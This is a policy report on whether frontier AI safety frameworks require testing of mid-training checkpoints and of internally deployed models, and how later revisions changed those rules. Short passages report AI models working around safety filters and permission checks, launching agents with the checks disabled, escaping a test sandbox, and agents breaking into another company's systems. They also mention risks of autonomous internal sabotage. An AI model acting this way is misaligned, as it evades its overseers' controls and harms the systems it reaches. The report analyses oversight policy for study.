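# Whether frontier AI safety frameworks require testing of models during training and of models used only inside the company

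## What a checkpoint, an internal deployment and a trigger are

In a frontier AI safety framework, a company that builds highly capable AI models states which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks describe capability thresholds and tie stronger safeguards to each. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model could, for instance, give real help to someone making a biological weapon. The first framework appeared in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework.

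A model exists for weeks or months before the public can use it, and the company's own staff may already rely on it during that time. It is hard to determine whether these three frameworks bind the company in that period, partly because a model does not come into being at a single moment.

### From the first training run to the last

Frontier companies publish little about how they train their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers the whole process in a few short paragraphs. The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, publishes everything about its much smaller Olmo models, so Olmo 3 can serve as an example of the training details that large companies don't disclose. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) even gives the number of days each stage took.

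The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, or weights, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Training began with pretraining, in which the model learned to predict the next fragment of text across 5.5 trillion fragments. This took about 45 days on up to 1,024 specialised chips. Developers save the weights at intervals during training so that they can resume from the last save after a crash. Each saved copy is a checkpoint. Anyone who has a checkpoint can load and test it, so testing can start early in pretraining and be repeated at every save.

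After pretraining the team trained two copies in parallel on a smaller, richer diet of mathematics, code and question-answering, merged their weights into one model and ran tests to decide which checkpoint to keep. A day of training on long documents followed. Then came post-training, about nine days in all, which turns a predictor of text into something that answers questions. It had three steps:

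- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers;
- preference tuning, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers;
- reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts problems and a reward follows good results.

For the first of these steps alone, the team trained four versions in parallel for 36 hours, each with a different setting, and then spent about 12 hours testing, merging and choosing versions. The team also developed separate lines of models from the Olmo 3 base models, one that reasons at length before it answers and one that replies directly, so the checkpoints of a single project form more of a tree than a single sequence.

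The order of the steps varies too. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes language models, followed several open models through their published checkpoints. OLMo 2's training ended with reinforcement learning (RL). Apertus 1.5 went through RL, then preference tuning, then a further alignment stage. Under a rule requiring a test "after RL", OLMo 2 would be tested as a finished model, but Apertus 1.5 would be tested before its training was complete.

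The word "mid-training" can be confusing because engineers also use it for one particular phase. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term, on hearsay, to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. According to *ReMiT* (2026), developers in that phase shift the data from general web text towards science, code and reasoning, and shrink each adjustment to the weights until it is close to zero. Olmo 3's parallel runs were mid-training in this sense and took about a day and a half. In the debate over safety frameworks, a mid-training checkpoint is any copy that the developer saves before training ends, whether in the first week of pretraining or on the last day of reinforcement learning. This report uses that broader sense from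 here on, and for Olmo 3 it covers nearly all of the 56 days.

### Why one test does not settle the matter

A model's ability can rise from one checkpoint to the next in at least three ways, so a developer may need to test more than once.

The simplest reason a checkpoint's results can understate a later model's capabilities is further training. Ettinger and colleagues saw gains at each step of post-training for their reasoning model. After releasing it, they continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days, more than twice as long as the original post-training, and got a stronger model, which they released as Olmo 3.1. Results from the last checkpoint before the extension would have understated Olmo 3.1's capabilities.

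The same weights can also do more once someone connects them to better tools, such as a search engine, a code base or a cluster of chips. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety research group Apollo Research, says that giving a model wider access inside an AI company may help it with difficult tasks but also increases the harm it could do.

A developer can also let the model compute for longer on each answer, for instance by writing out more reasoning first. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, remark in passing that this can raise a model's effective ability far beyond what its training computation would suggest. They rely on earlier work for this claim and do not establish the size of the effect.

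Giving a model new tools or more computation for reasoning doesn't change its weights, so it creates no new checkpoint. A company could test every checkpoint it saved and still miss a jump in ability that came from either one.

Test results also depend on which version of a model the tester uses. Anthropic takes "snapshots" at various points in training and also keeps "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training to refuse harmful requests. In one test, it asked for simulated online influence campaigns, one to suppress votes and one to polarise a country. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, while the fully trained version refused both tasks. Testing only the fully trained version would have shown that the refusals held, but very little about what the model could do without them. The results in Anthropic's system card come from the final snapshots unless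 the company notes otherwise.

Testing everything all the time also has drawbacks. Olmo's developers found that tests used a growing share of their computing budget during post-training, partly because reasoning models write long answers. They also point out that models trained with little computation often score no better than chance on mathematics and code. Their evidence concerns small models, but early checkpoints of large ones probably have a similar problem, so a low score may mean only that the ability has not shown up yet. The case for testing checkpoints is strongest late in training, when the scores are more informative and the model is close to the one people will use.

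### Staff use, and then release

Internal deployment is the use of a model by its developer's own staff or systems for real work. Researchers define its scope differently. Stix and colleagues define it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that an internally deployed system is performing tasks and producing value, while one in development is not yet in operation. Charnock and colleagues define it by the type of work, counting any model the company uses for privileged work such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can buy the same model.

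If internal deployment is defined by exclusivity, it ends on the day of release, even though staff may keep using the model in the same way and with far more access than any customer has. The task-based and "real work" definitions avoid this problem. The definitions mostly agree on models that only staff can use, which is where the frameworks are hardest to interpret.

Stix and colleagues record that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Internal use can begin before training ends. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that staff used its Mythos model widely in the later stages of development. Access might extend to the whole company, a few teams, the leadership, or other AI systems that call on the model without a person in between. The model's work ranges from answering a question to running a project as a kind of virtual colleague.

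Much of what researchers wrote about internal deployment in 2025 was, by their own account, informed guesswork, because companies disclosed so little. Anthropic has since monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and reported that the model sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very rarely launched helper agents with the permission checks switched off. Together these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the company judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursue an aim of its own. Anthropic could only have obtained these figures by monitoring staff use.

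Internal use also lacks the distinct versions that make public release easy to regulate. Customers want stable versions, so a company ships numbered ones. Kwon and Casper argue that inside the company, developers can keep fine-tuning a system on their own data and connecting it to other systems, so it may change in small, continual steps. They infer this from incentives and do not measure it. If they are right, a rule to "test before internal deployment" sets a deadline for the first test but not for the next one.

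External deployment means making the model available to anyone outside the developer, and it can also happen in steps. Outside evaluators may get a version before launch, with or without its refusal training. Vetted organisations may get a more permissive version than the public does. For example, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic offered Fable to everyone, with extra safeguards, and Mythos only to approved users. The last chance to test before release therefore depends on which group's access counts as release, and testing can continue afterwards.

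### What a trigger sets off

A trigger is an event or finding that obliges a developer to act under its framework. Events include a set amount of further training, a date, staff starting to use the model, or a decision to launch it. The most important finding is a test result showing that the model has reached or passed a capability threshold. A trigger can create any of three obligations, which companies and their critics often treat as the same.

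The first is a duty to test. The second is a duty to have safeguards. These may protect the weights from theft, limit what users can get from the model or, when staff are the users, log and check what the model does on the company's systems. The third is a duty to publish, usually in a system card that describes one model or in a periodic report on risk.

A framework can require testing before release without requiring safeguards or public reporting until release. Suppose a framework calls for tests every three months, including during training, but requires safeguards only before a model over the threshold goes to customers, and a public report only at launch. An unfinished model crosses the threshold in a test in March. Staff start using it in April, and it launches in October. The company has tested the model during training, as it promised, but its staff use it for six months without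 the safeguards that customers will get, and the public knows nothing about it until October.

The duties also depend on one another. If a test finding triggers safeguards, a late test delays the safeguards and everything else that depends on the finding. A trigger such as the start of staff use avoids this delay, but someone in the company must decide when that use has started.

Of the twelve frameworks surveyed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine address when or how often to test, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. It is therefore fairly common for a framework to apply before a model is released. But the survey only counts whether an element is present, so a vague sentence about development scores the same as a firm one.

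### Training, testing and working

In principle, a model is either in training, while the developer is still changing its weights, under test, while someone measures what it can do, or in use, with people depending on its output. A framework can set different duties for each situation if people can tell them apart.

Testing often cannot be separated from internal deployment. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists what the two models did during "prerelease testing", including helping the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. This was testing, in that the company was learning what its models could do, but it was also internal deployment by any of the definitions above, because the engineers needed the migrations done.

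Tests can also lead to unintended action on real systems. Many current tests involve agents, which are models that pursue a task over many steps by running commands and using tools. Testers confine them to a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. While an outside partner was testing Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in the sandbox and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. A much more serious incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test broke into another company's systems. Nobody had put the models to work in either case, so a framework that requires safeguards only once staff start using a model would not have required any.

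Training raises the same difficulty because reinforcement learning has models act in practice environments, some of which involve operating a computer. If such an environment is not fully isolated, a partly trained checkpoint can reach systems outside it. A safety team then learns more from a list of what the model can access than from whether the activity is called "training".

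## How the first frameworks tied testing to growth in training compute (2023 to mid-2024)

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a first framework between September 2023 and May 2024. All three used growth in training compute as the main trigger for testing. Models tend to become more capable with more training compute, so a company that tests each time compute grows by a fixed multiple should always have fairly recent evidence of what its newest model can do. The companies chose different multiples, and all three later loosened them.

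Computation alone is a poor measure of growth, because better methods let a developer train an equally good model with less computation. The frameworks therefore counted effective compute, which version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) defined as roughly the computation that training a model would have taken without any improvement in methods. If a company uses ten times as much computation as it did on its last model, and its methods have become four times as efficient, effective compute has grown 40-fold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also multiplies the two factors, so threefold growth in each makes a ninefold "effective scaleup".

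### Three schedules

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023. In it, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it adapted from the biosafety levels used by laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company placed its models of the time at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities that do not yet add much risk. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

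Anthropic wrote that it "will" test for the abilities of the next level after every fourfold jump in effective compute, "including if this occurs mid-training". It also committed to testing every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

OpenAI (2023) chose a shorter interval in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December. It undertook to test as often as necessary to catch any non-trivial change in ability before, during and after training. This "would include" testing after any increase in effective compute of more than twofold and any major algorithmic breakthrough. OpenAI would also test checkpoints periodically during training runs. Its summary of the framework was firmer about the twofold rule. In the passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would evaluate all its frontier models, "including at every 2x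 effective compute increase during training runs". Taken together, these statements were also a commitment. OpenAI set no calendar interval for tests, although the testing team had to report to the company's leadership and board every month.

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had the widest interval and the weakest wording. Google was "aiming" to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and for every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It estimated that a sixfold increase meant a model about 2 to 2.5 times larger. That fits the rule of thumb that training compute grows with model size multiplied by the amount of data. If both grow at the same rate, a sixfold increase in compute makes each about 2.4 times larger (the square root of six).

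Google's testing schedule did not mention unfinished training runs. The company planned to pause development in some cases, which suggests that it meant to test models it was still developing. It aimed to have the framework working by early 2025, so the schedule was only a plan for its first months.

### How a safety buffer works

Under any testing schedule, a model could cross a capability threshold between tests. Anthropic therefore made its tests easier to pass than the threshold, so that a model would trigger a warning well before it reached the threshold. The gap between the warning and the threshold is the safety buffer.

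Suppose a model would cross the threshold at an effective compute of T. With a sixfold buffer, it begins to pass the warning tests at T/6. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model just before that point and finds nothing. Under its schedule, the next test comes after another fourfold growth in effective compute, at 4 × T/6, or two thirds of T. The model now passes the warning tests, and its effective compute can still grow by half before it crosses the threshold. In general, the factor by which compute can still grow in the worst case is the buffer divided by the interval between tests, here 6/4 = 1.5. Anthropic aimed for a buffer larger than the interval so that training could safely continue while its staff ran the tests.

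Google matched its buffer to its testing interval. It wanted to be confident that a model would pass its warning tests before coming within sixfold growth, or three months of fine-tuning, of the threshold. If a model becomes able to pass them only at exactly that distance, then in the worst case the next test falls due just as the model reaches the threshold, which leaves no room (6/6 = 1). Google could have made up for this by making its tests easier still or by pausing training during each round of tests. OpenAI set no buffer and relied on forecasts, with some safeguards falling due once the company expected a model to reach a given level of risk.

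This arithmetic assumes that someone can design a test that a model passes with one-sixth of the compute it would need to reach the threshold. Anthropic's draft tests for autonomy were a rough attempt at this. They consisted of five sample tasks, such as building a simple worm that spreads across undefended machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and passing half the tasks set off the warning. Anthropic described the 50% mark as conservative but offered no calculation linking it to a factor of six. Its definition of ASL-3 used the same mark, so, read literally, the warning and the threshold were the same point, with no buffer between them.

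### A run that grows 40-fold

The table uses the example of a developer whose last model was fully tested and had an effective compute of 1, and whose next run will end at 40. For simplicity, it assumes that methods stay fixed during the run, so effective compute rises in proportion to the computation spent. It leaves out the three-month rules and treats Google's schedule as if it covered unfinished runs.

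| Schedule | Tests due at an effective compute of | Share of the run complete at each test | Largest untested gain between tests | Growth after the last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4, 16 | 10%, 40% | 4-fold | 2.5-fold |
| OpenAI | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 80% | 2-fold | 1.25-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 6, 36 | 15%, 90% | 6-fold | 1.1-fold |

OpenAI also committed to testing before and after training, which adds two tests to its five. If Google had tested only the finished model, its one test would have come after a 40-fold increase in compute, far more than a sixfold buffer could cover.

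Tests based on multiples of compute also cluster early in a run, when scores are least informative, because each interval takes several times as much compute as the one before. Under Anthropic's fourfold rule, a run that ends at 40 units of compute has its last test at 16 units, 40% of the way through. The remaining 60% includes no further test because compute grows only 2.5-fold.

The finished model might then reach customers without a new test. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes much the same practice, in which the company ran pre-deployment tests on models with four times the compute of the last one tested, tested during training if a run reached that threshold, and re-tested its most capable model every three months. The three-month rule would have required a test of the finished model in this example, but possibly after its release.

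How much warning the developer gets depends on where the threshold lies. If it lies at 25, a sixfold buffer puts the warning point at about 4.2. Anthropic's test at 4 comes slightly too early to detect it, so the warning comes from the test at 16, when the model is at 64% of the threshold. A threshold at 37 is a bad case for Google's schedule, because it puts the warning point at about 6.2, just after the test at 6. The next test, at 36, comes when the model is less than 3% short of the threshold, and training could easily reach it before the testers finished.

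### Staff use before release

Anthropic treated staff use as a form of deployment. Its safeguards for ASL-3 models applied whenever anyone produced outputs from one, "externally or internally". The company would automatically check its own staff's use for misuse, keep logs of all internal inputs and outputs for at least 30 days, and monitor them for harmful use or for unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions. It counted RL training and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, as internal use. The logging requirement therefore covered ASL-3 models during training and testing as well as in everyday staff use. It applied only to ASL-3 models, and the start of staff use did not by itself trigger a test.

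OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* defined deployment more narrowly, in a footnote, as the range of ways of releasing a technology "for external impact". The framework graded a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards, and OpenAI could deploy only models that scored medium or below after safeguards. Under that definition, the limit did not cover use by OpenAI's own staff.

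One kind of high-risk model could carry out new, open-ended machine learning tasks in a company's production code, a significant step towards improving itself. OpenAI could not release such a model until it had reduced the risk to medium, but its researchers could use the model for that work. The main protection at this stage was security against theft, which OpenAI wrote "might require" limiting access to named people and running the model only in restricted environments.

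Google DeepMind mentioned staff use in the top two of its four levels of deployment safeguards. The lower of these called for some protection against improper internal access, such as automated monitoring and logging of large-scale internal deployments, and the highest called for "highly restricted and monitored internal use". But Google DeepMind described these measures as illustrative and had not yet decided which level each threshold would require. It also left the risk of misaligned AI to future versions of the framework, although that risk is one of the main reasons to monitor a model that only staff can use.

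The duty to publish results came even later. Anthropic committed to sharing test results publicly after deployment, where possible. OpenAI's reports and decisions went to its board and, with redactions, to its staff. Google was still exploring whether to alert outside bodies when a model triggered a warning in its tests. A model used only inside the company could therefore trigger a warning without the public being told.

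### Training a model that has crossed a threshold

If a model passed Anthropic's warning tests and the security measures for the next level were ready, the company had only to activate them before training continued. If they were not ready, it had to pause training and find out how close the danger was. There were three possible outcomes:

- If the test had been too sensitive, Anthropic would write new tests and update the policy before resuming.
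- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
- If the model had already crossed, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and its leaders would decide whether to delete them.

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on the British government's proposals, Anthropic described its commitment to pause scaling or delay release as perhaps the most notable part of its policy. A critic in the forum discussion *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* objected that the policy did not strictly require a pause and that Anthropic had presented it misleadingly. The policy does contain an explicit instruction to stop training. But the commitment still depended on the company's willingness to keep it, because Anthropic itself judged whether a test had been too sensitive,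 and its board could amend the policy as long as the published document showed the change before it took effect.

OpenAI allowed training to continue at high risk and set its limit at critical risk, which a model would reach if it could, for instance, do AI research fully autonomously. By the time a model reached that level, OpenAI had to have safeguards in place that reduced the risk to high. It also wanted dependable evidence that the model would not begin critical-risk tasks unless explicitly told to. Work to make the model safer could continue in the meantime.

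Google's framework gave the company the most flexibility. If a model reached the thresholds in the warning tests before safeguards were ready, Google would either pause further deployment or development, or add measures such as more precise warning tests, in which case training could continue.

### Why the schedules were hard to apply

A compute schedule works only if the company can measure effective compute, and the frameworks gave little detail on how to do so. Anthropic suggested tracking measures such as cross-entropy loss, which shows how badly a model predicts unseen text. Loss falls fairly regularly as compute grows, so a developer can plot the curve for its old methods and read off how much compute those methods would have needed to match the new model. Google proposed using scaling laws, the equations that describe such curves, to combine model size, data, algorithmic progress and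 compute into one figure. OpenAI's main text used the term "effective compute" without defining it.

Neither method measures dangerous ability directly. For example, training a model to use hacking tools might barely improve its prediction of ordinary text. The Federation of American Scientists noted in *Scaling AI Safely* that researchers remain unsure how a model's size relates to its capabilities, and that smaller models with better capabilities would not be surprising.

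The buffer also depends on capabilities rising smoothly with effective compute. Anthropic acknowledged in May 2024 that each new generation of its models had emergent capabilities, which made the next generation unusually hard to predict. If a capability appears suddenly within a single fourfold increase in effective compute, there is no early warning, however large the buffer is.

Tests in the middle of a run could also understate what the finished model would do. To reduce that risk, Anthropic planned to fine-tune checkpoints before testing them, and to consider full fine-tuning at higher safety levels. It was still unclear how hard the testers should try, because, as Anthropic pointed out, no clear line separates drawing out a dangerous ability from training a model to have it. A member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team later conceded, in a comment on the forum post *Anthropic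 rewrote its RSP*, that there had been "significant under-elicitation", meaning that the testers had got less out of the models than they could have. They thought the models were far enough from the thresholds for the risk to stay low.

A three-month testing interval leaves little time for thorough tests. Multiple-choice questions are quick to run, but Anthropic found that trials comparing people with and without access to a model were slow, and that realistic environments for autonomous tasks took a lot of engineering. According to AI Productivity, the company disclosed that it had completed some evaluations three days late in the policy's first year. Anthropic moved to a six-month interval in October 2024 and explained, in a passage quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, that the shorter interval had made teams prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones.

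The hardest problem was progress that needs little computation. Anthropic partly foresaw this. Its policy classed a model as ASL-3 if post-training worth less than 1% of its total training cost could make it dangerous, so testers had to try such improvements in advance. Better fine-tuning should also count towards effective compute under Anthropic's definition, but it might barely change the model's loss on unseen text, and it would add no more than 1% to the computation used. Only the three-month rule would reliably trigger new tests of such a model.

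OpenAI's framework had no such rule for tests. It set only a general duty to catch any non-trivial change and mentioned algorithmic breakthroughs. In April 2025, the company wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that advances in reasoning let it improve models more frequently and "sometimes without major new training runs". A developer in that position could produce several markedly better models in a row without reaching the twofold trigger.

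## How the revisions of 2024 and 2025 treated training and staff use

All three companies rewrote their frameworks between October 2024 and September 2025. Anthropic published version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024 and amended it in March and May 2025. Google DeepMind issued version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025 and version 3.0 in September. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated 15 April.

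In these revisions, almost every company loosened its rules on testing models during training. OpenAI and, by September 2025, Google DeepMind gave more attention to use by staff, while Anthropic's changes went in both directions. The companies also changed their thresholds, committees and paperwork, but this section covers only whether a company still had to test a model before its training was finished and whether use by staff triggered any duty. The table compares each revision with the text it replaced.

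| Revision | Testing of unfinished models | Staff use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 to 2.2 | Narrower: no explicit duty to test mid-run, twice the calendar interval, no fixed buffer | Mixed: lighter controls against misuse, a new duty to address misalignment |
| OpenAI 2 | Narrower: a checkpoint only if forecasts justify it, in place of a test at every doubling | Wider: major internal agents count, and one threshold calls for safeguards against misalignment |
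| Google DeepMind 2.0 | Mixed: training mentioned for the first time, but no interval | Narrower: a safety review only before general release |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | Narrower: a full risk assessment due only at the first external deployment | Wider: a safety review before large internal deployments of models that speed up AI research |

### Testing before training ends

Anthropic split its testing into a preliminary and a comprehensive assessment. The preliminary assessment determined whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment. A model met that standard if its effective compute had grown at least fourfold, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Other models needed no further testing, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could order a comprehensive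 assessment at any time.

Anthropic compares each new model with the last one it fully tested, so small increases in effective compute add up. If each model has 1.7 times the effective compute of the one before, the third has 4.9 times as much as the last fully tested model and triggers a full assessment.

Version 2.0 also changed how Anthropic planned to measure effective compute. In 2023 the company had suggested tracking how well a model predicts unseen text. It now planned to track performance on material related to its thresholds, such as coding and science, and convert any gain into the extra training computation that would have produced it. This partly answers the objection that text prediction is a poor measure of dangerous ability. But Anthropic planned to use the measure during pretraining and acknowledged that it had no metric for later improvements, so the schedule for testing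 those still depended on elapsed time.

Anthropic said it had doubled the calendar interval from three months to six because frequent testing left too little room for thorough testing. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company reviewed the policy's first year and reported that one set of evaluations had run three days late and that it had used the extra time to improve the tests. It also found that standard techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers, might have slightly improved performance in some evaluations. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of its own compliance.

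A three-day delay is a weak reason to add three months to the testing interval. The missed techniques are a better reason, because a poor test done on time can give false reassurance. But the longer interval also relaxes the only rule that reliably catches gains from post-training.

It is less clear whether the new schedule still applied to unfinished models, because Version 2.0 dropped the explicit promise to test in the middle of a run. It refers to "new and existing models" without defining when a training run becomes a new model. Other provisions suggest that Anthropic still meant to test during runs. It planned to track effective compute in pretraining, and it wanted to complete the full assessment "ideally" within about a month of a model reaching the fourfold mark. If a model passed that mark halfway through pretraining, the month would start then, and training could continue in the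 meantime. The duty to test during training therefore probably survived, but readers have to infer it from several clauses.

In the earlier example of a run that grows 40-fold, the full assessments still come at 4-fold and 16-fold, but the finished model now doesn't need another until six months of improvements have accumulated. Customers may have been using it for much of that time.

Anthropic also gave up its sixfold safety buffer, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine precisely how large a buffer should be. Instead, staff would informally forecast how far scores might rise before the next round of evaluations. If a model scored just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold growth. Without a fixed buffer, nobody outside the company can work out how much room a model has left after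 a warning.

One change made the policy stricter by requiring Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. If it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold.

OpenAI retreated further from testing during training. Version 2 drops both the test at every doubling of effective compute and the periodic tests of checkpoints, and OpenAI did not mention either removal in its list of twelve key changes. The only remaining provision for such testing applies if forecasts and threat models point to a possible severe risk during development, in which case the company will "select an appropriate checkpoint during development" and apply the framework to it. OpenAI makes the forecast, decides whether it justifies a test and picks the checkpoint. The duty therefore begins only after OpenAI has decided that a model might be dangerous, even though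 an early test is one of the better ways to find that out.

The company abandoned compute multiples because its reasoning models were improving without much extra training. It turned to automated "scalable evaluations", required for every covered model before deployment, and added slower "deep dives" by experts where necessary. But this doesn't justify ending tests of checkpoints, because automation makes those tests easier to run.

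In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the new text, Zach Stein-Perlman made a different complaint about timing, that OpenAI had rushed tests in the past to finish them before a launch. He thought that if the company was unwilling to delay launches, a safety buffer would be better than squeezing all the testing in beforehand, but Version 2 does not set one.

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind dropped the sixfold and three-month testing intervals it had aimed for. It wrote instead that it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might show an exceptional jump in capability. It also mentioned training for the first time, writing that it would assess the likelihood of dangerous capabilities before and during training "where appropriate".

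Version 3.0 sets a more definite but later trigger for risk assessment. Google DeepMind conducts an assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model, and again for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance. The company "may" run general capability tests, in areas such as coding and reasoning, after a pretraining or post-training run ends to help it decide whether a risk assessment is needed. Google also wrote that it carries out parts of the assessment at various points in development, but it named no point before release at which it must do so.

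### Safeguards while training continues

A test during training protects more if a bad result can stop the run. Anthropic kept such a rule for one situation, when a model needed ASL-3 security but the company had not yet put it in place. This security is meant to protect a model's weights from criminals and most other non-state attackers. In that situation, Anthropic committed not to train another model of equal or greater capability. Its staff would compare the two models during pretraining and pause the new run if it reached the earlier model's effective compute.

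Training could resume once the security was ready, even if Anthropic had not finished the safeguards against misuse. This makes sense for the threats the company had in mind, because outsiders cannot misuse a model they cannot reach, but a thief can take its weights at any stage. Anthropic also set conditions for storing a model, so the security requirement also covered finished models that it had not released. If it could provide neither ASL-3 security nor an interim equivalent, it would delete the weights.

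OpenAI divided its duties between two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches Critical if it poses a meaningful risk of opening a new kind of route to such harm, with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model at High could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model at Critical could, among other things, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

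A model that reaches High needs safeguards before deployment, but security against theft must already be in place during development. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The company had not yet worked out what safeguards would be good enough at Critical, and it committed to halt further development of such a model until it had. It also wrote that additional safeguards are needed during development even if a model is only forecast to reach Critical.

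This was the firmest commitment to stop training in OpenAI's text, but it had two weaknesses. First, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, so a new rule might replace the halt before it ever applied. Second, OpenAI could observe one of the two criteria for Critical in AI self-improvement only after its own researchers had used the model for months. A model meets that criterion if it brings about a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI called this a lagging indicator and relied on the other criterion, that the model is a superhuman research agent, to give earlier notice.

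In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that if the available safeguards were insufficient, its response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". It dropped that sentence from version 3.0 and made deployment safeguards a condition of external deployment and, for one group of thresholds, of large internal deployment, but "not further development". Because the earlier sentence said only "may", the company had never been obliged to put either on hold. Security against theft was relevant to development in both versions.

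### Lighter controls for Anthropic's own staff

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy still listed employees among the users its deployment safeguards had to cover, but it no longer held their use to the same standard as public use. Products open to anyone had to withstand intensive red-teaming, while access controls and monitoring together were enough for internal use, safety testing and use by sufficiently trusted outsiders. Under the policy, these measures "could include" vetting, secure access, monitoring, keeping logs and plans for responding to incidents. Version 2.0 also dropped the 2023 policy's 30-day minimum for keeping logs and the sentence that counted RL training as internal use.

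There are sensible reasons to treat staff differently from the public when the concern is misuse by people. A company knows who its employees are, while a public product faces anonymous users who may try to jailbreak it, or trick it into giving help it should refuse. Safety testers also need versions of the model that do not refuse. But a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, may be more dangerous in staff use than in a public product because it has more access to the company's systems.

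Anthropic dealt with that risk through a threshold for models that can do AI research. Version 2.0 set it at the ability either to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company or to dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic said it expected to require a strong "affirmative case" about the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals. In March 2025, it split the threshold in two and made the case mandatory at the lower level, AI R&D-4. The case must identify the most immediate risks from misaligned goals and explain how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels, using evidence about the model's abilities, its alignment, and measures such as monitoring.

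This requirement does not depend on release, so it would apply to a model that only staff used. Whether it would also hold up training is uncertain, because Anthropic wrote that ASL-3 security alone was sufficient to continue a run and did not mention the affirmative case at that point. Testing for the threshold also began late. Anthropic considered it enough to show that a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Only when a model reached that milestone would the company start to test for the full threshold. (Anthropic called the milestone a "checkpoint", although it is a level of ability and has nothing to do with saved copies of a model.)

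In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its ASL-3 security had to stop. Earlier versions of its framework had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded any insider who has, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic argued that few employees would be capable of stealing a model, and that large numbers of people were more likely to gain dangerous help with weapons through a jailbreak than through theft. For AI R&D-4, it wrote that the threat generally did not depend on theft and instead involved "AI systems engaging in autonomous internal sabotage". That supports the narrower security rule, and it also means that Anthropic already saw the main danger of a research-capable model as arising inside the company, whether or not the model was released.

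### The systems OpenAI covered

OpenAI's beta framework had left staff use out of its definition of deployment. Version 2 covers new deployments, and updates to old ones, whenever the system might plausibly reach a threshold and no existing report on safeguards deals with the risk. OpenAI gave four examples:

- frontier models that it plans "to deploy externally";
- "any agentic system (including significant agents deployed only internally)" that substantially advances the frontier of capability;
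- existing models whose conditions of use change significantly, for instance because OpenAI releases the weights or lets customers fine-tune them;
- "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability", where a distilled model is a smaller one trained to imitate a larger one.

OpenAI's clause on internal agents extended coverage more than any other change in the revisions. OpenAI must run the automated tests on every covered model before deployment, which for an agent that only staff will use means before they start working with it. Stein-Perlman criticized much of the framework but praised this wide scope.

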